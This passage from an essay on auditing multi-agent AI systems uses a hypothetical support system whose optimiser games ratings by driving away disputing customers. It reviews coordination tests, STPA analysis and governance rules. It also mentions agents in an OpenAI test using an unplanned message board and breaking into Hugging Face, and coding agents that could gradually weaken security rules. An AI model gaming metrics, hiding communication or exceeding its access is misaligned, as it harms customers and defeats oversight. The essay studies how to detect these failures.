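| Problems solved per day | 845 | 701 |

Customers with simple problems give an average of 4.6 stars throughout, and those who dispute a bill and finish the chat give an average of 3. The overall average rises only because fewer of the dissatisfied customers finish the chat.

Separate checks of the components would find nothing wrong. The agent still solves the same share of problems for customers who stay, the grader's predictions are accurate, and the optimiser selects the instructions with the highest grades. The company's measure of the whole service has also improved. A joint test would also miss the problem if it lasted only a day or used simulated customers who never lose patience.

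**Disturbing and replacing parts.** The auditor now limits the agent to two questions per chat. The share of disputing customers who give up falls from 80% to 10% the next day, but three weeks later it is back at 78%. By then the optimiser has selected instructions for the agent to ask these customers to find their old statements first. The high dropout rate returned through a different mechanism, which suggests that the system is steering towards it.

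The auditor repeats the test several times, changing one part on each occasion.

| Part changed | Disputing customers who give up, three weeks after the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Different language model as the agent | 74% |
| Grader no longer retrained | 77% |
| Another supplier's optimiser | 79% |
| Optimiser switched off | 10% |

The outcome depends on having an optimiser, but another supplier's product produces the same one. The auditor should therefore examine the data any optimiser in this position would receive: a set of grades that leaves out everyone who gave up.

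The grader predicts ratings and the optimiser raises those predictions, like the critic and actor in reinforcement learning. Together they may be maximising the average rating of customers who finish, which is not the written objective of either component. The auditor's one-agent model assumes that the whole system has this goal, while the many-agent model simulates the three components separately.

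The auditor then goes back to the system as it was before the limit on questions and makes three other changes, one at a time. Before each change, she records both models' predictions of the share of disputing customers who will give up. Her baseline is a forecast that the share will stay at 80%.

| Change | One-agent model | Many-agent model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned chats count as one star | 0% | 5% | 4% |
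| Disputing customers get a credit and become the most satisfied group | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| A fault makes the grader overrate chats about disputed bills | 80% | 5% | 7% |

The one-agent model predicts the effects of the first two changes almost as well as the detailed model does. The credit is especially informative, because a system that was simply avoiding disputed bills would have kept driving those customers away. The one-agent model fails to predict the effect of the faulty grader because it contains no grader. The auditor should therefore report for which kinds of change the model's predictions hold. Three changes are too few to show that the model is a valid causal abstraction.

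The comparison also suggests counting abandoned chats as one star. Losing 80% of the disputing customers then lowers the average from 4.12 to 3.64, so the optimiser no longer favours instructions that drive them away.

**Recording evidence.** Logs from the separate components would leave out the facts most useful to the auditor: how many customers started and finished a chat, which grades led the optimiser to choose each version of the instructions, and her own predictions before each change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging the whole chain of actions and giving every running copy of an agent its own identity. It adds that even a complete log may contain no decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions can combine to cause harm. Investigators can then attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group.

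### A statistical test for coordination

An auditor who can't interfere with a system may still have a record of what its agents did. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops several tests that search such records for *synergy*, information that agents' actions provide jointly but not individually.

Suppose a lamp lights up whenever two tossed coins show different sides. An observer learns nothing about the lamp from one coin but can work out its state from both, so all the information is synergistic. Two thermometers in the same room, by contrast, give mostly *redundant* information, because reading either one is enough.

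Riedl splits the information that two agents' current actions, X₁ and X₂, give about a later outcome, T, into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

U₁ is the information that only the first agent provides, U₂ is the information that only the second provides, R is the redundancy and S is the synergy. In the example of the coins and the lamp, the total is one bit, all of it synergy.

The agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They could not see the other guesses and did not know the size of the group.

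Identical agents often get stuck in this game. If the target is 105, the total is too low when ten agents all say 10 and too high when they all say 11. They can succeed only by making different guesses from one another, for example if five say 10 and five say 11.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

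| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses help to predict the group's next error, after correcting for chance | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest groups | More groups | Most groups |

Riedl concludes that the third prompt turned collections of agents into integrated groups with a shared aim, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl takes this to mean that agents need to agree on a goal while contributing different things to it.

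The tests can produce false positives. Short games provide little data, and information estimates from small samples tend to be too high. Agents that all narrow their guesses over time can also look coordinated when they are only reacting to the same feedback. Riedl therefore compared the real records with shuffled ones and, in some tests, subtracted the behaviour of simple simulated agents that did not coordinate.

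The choice of baseline can reverse the result. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the simulated agents' behaviour, only groups with the third prompt showed significant synergy between pairs. When he subtracted a straight-line trend instead, only the groups with the other two prompts did. He considers the simulated agents the stricter baseline, but an auditor who tried both could reach either conclusion by reporting only one.

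The tests are also hard to apply to a single system. A group passes one of them if its current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do. Only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% significance level, no more than we would expect by chance. The evidence became strong only when Riedl pooled hundreds of groups, but an auditor may have only one group to test.

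Synergy is also different from a goal. Riedl notes that it can arise in very simple systems, such as models of contagion. Conversely, a naming-game group whose members always say M would show no synergy, because nothing is left to predict, but it might still restore the convention after a disturbance. The test is therefore more useful for choosing which systems to disturb than as a substitute for disturbing them. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should apply tests of this kind before claiming that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

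### Examining control loops

Safety engineers have long dealt with accidents in which no part breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had sensors on its legs to detect the ground, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

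*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) looks for such problems in control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about the effects. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops and ask how each control action could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four possibilities:

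- the controller does not give a command that safety requires
- it gives an unsafe command
- it gives a safe command too early or too late
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the broadband example, the optimiser controls the support agent by issuing instructions and receives grades as feedback. A diagram of this loop would show that no feedback arrives from customers who give up, so analysts could find the problem before the company ran the system.

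They would find it only if they had listed unsolved problems as a loss and drawn every channel. A diagram of OpenAI's test in July 2026 might well have left out the agents' unplanned message board. STPA can help an auditor map the system and choose what to disturb, but it does not show whether the system will restore an outcome after a repair. The auditor still has to run the system to find that out.

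Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change the company's software. They based the company on public documents from real developers. Reviewers judge changes one at a time, so they could miss a gradual weakening of the company's security rules. According to the documents, someone can expand the use of a model, but nobody is named as having the power to reduce it.

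Testing the model alone would not reveal either gap. But Carlucci and colleagues point out that real companies may have unpublished arrangements, and that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same documents.

### Access across companies

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts systems by how much governance the agents share:

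- Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow common rules, but none controls the whole system.
- In *open environments*, there is no central authority.

The framework covers four types of failure. Agents may misunderstand each other, spread errors, pursue conflicting interests or damage the environment they share. For each failure it examines, the framework suggests controls and identifies who could apply them. A company can misjudge which group its system belongs to. For example, if a broadband customer uses his own AI agent for the chat, the system now includes an agent that the company does not control.

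The framework advises organisations to test all the agents together, starting with a few in a closed environment. Testers should then introduce faults, such as missing agents, corrupted messages and delayed replies, and measure whether the system recovers. This is close to the disturbance test, but while an engineer usually wants a system to recover from a fault, an auditor also has to check whether an outcome that nobody requested has returned.

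An organisation with singular governance can carry out all five steps of the audit itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that, under federated governance, members should share monitoring data so that someone can look for signs such as synchronised price changes and halt the agents if necessary. Competing sellers could misuse such data to coordinate, so it would be safer for a regulator or another outsider to hold it.

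Some audits need less cooperation. A regret audit relies mainly on one seller's own data, and researchers tested Meta's advertising system by buying adverts, although they could not remove a rival bidder. By contrast, the METR and Redwood investigators depended on transcripts that only OpenAI could supply. In an open environment, there may be nobody with the authority to replace a component and observe the effect.

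### What the law covers

Laws on advanced AI mostly place duties on the developer of a single model or product. Carlucci and colleagues cite California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers evaluate and reduce systemic risks. They add that most frameworks for loss of control focus on misbehaviour by the model itself.

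The EU's AI Act has the same emphasis. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate that model. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will go somewhat further. Article 15 calls for resilience to errors caused by interaction with other systems. If a system keeps learning after release, the article also requires its developers to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

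These rules would apply to AI that targets job adverts, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Ordinary retail pricing is not on the list. The duties also fall on each provider separately, so two providers could both comply without anyone running their systems together or replacing one to see how the other reacts.

### Cost and the case for ordinary monitoring

Testing a whole system takes a lot of computation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each run. In the broadband example, the five tests in the replacement table each lasted three weeks. Repeating each one ten times would take about a million simulated chats.

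Leveson and Thomas say STPA takes much less time and money than older methods of hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and says it needs experts, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls cost the main obstacle to its wider use. Both papers' claims are compatible with Leveson and Thomas's, since the older methods are demanding too.

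AI models can read logs more cheaply than people can, but they may share the weaknesses of the agents they examine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Ordinary monitoring of outcomes is useful but not enough. If the broadband company had counted the customers who gave up, it would have noticed the problem easily, without asking whether its software had a goal, and that is a good reason to count them. But the company had chosen to track ratings, which were improving, and it could not have tracked every outcome that might matter. Monitoring would also not have warned it in advance that a limit on questions would stop working within three weeks.

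For most systems, a sensible compromise is to monitor a wide range of outcomes and begin a full audit when a problem returns in a new form after someone has fixed it. The repair, which the company was going to make anyway, then serves as a disturbance test.

Waiting for a problem to return is riskier when a single occurrence could do serious damage. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, but staff let the run that triggered the alert continue.
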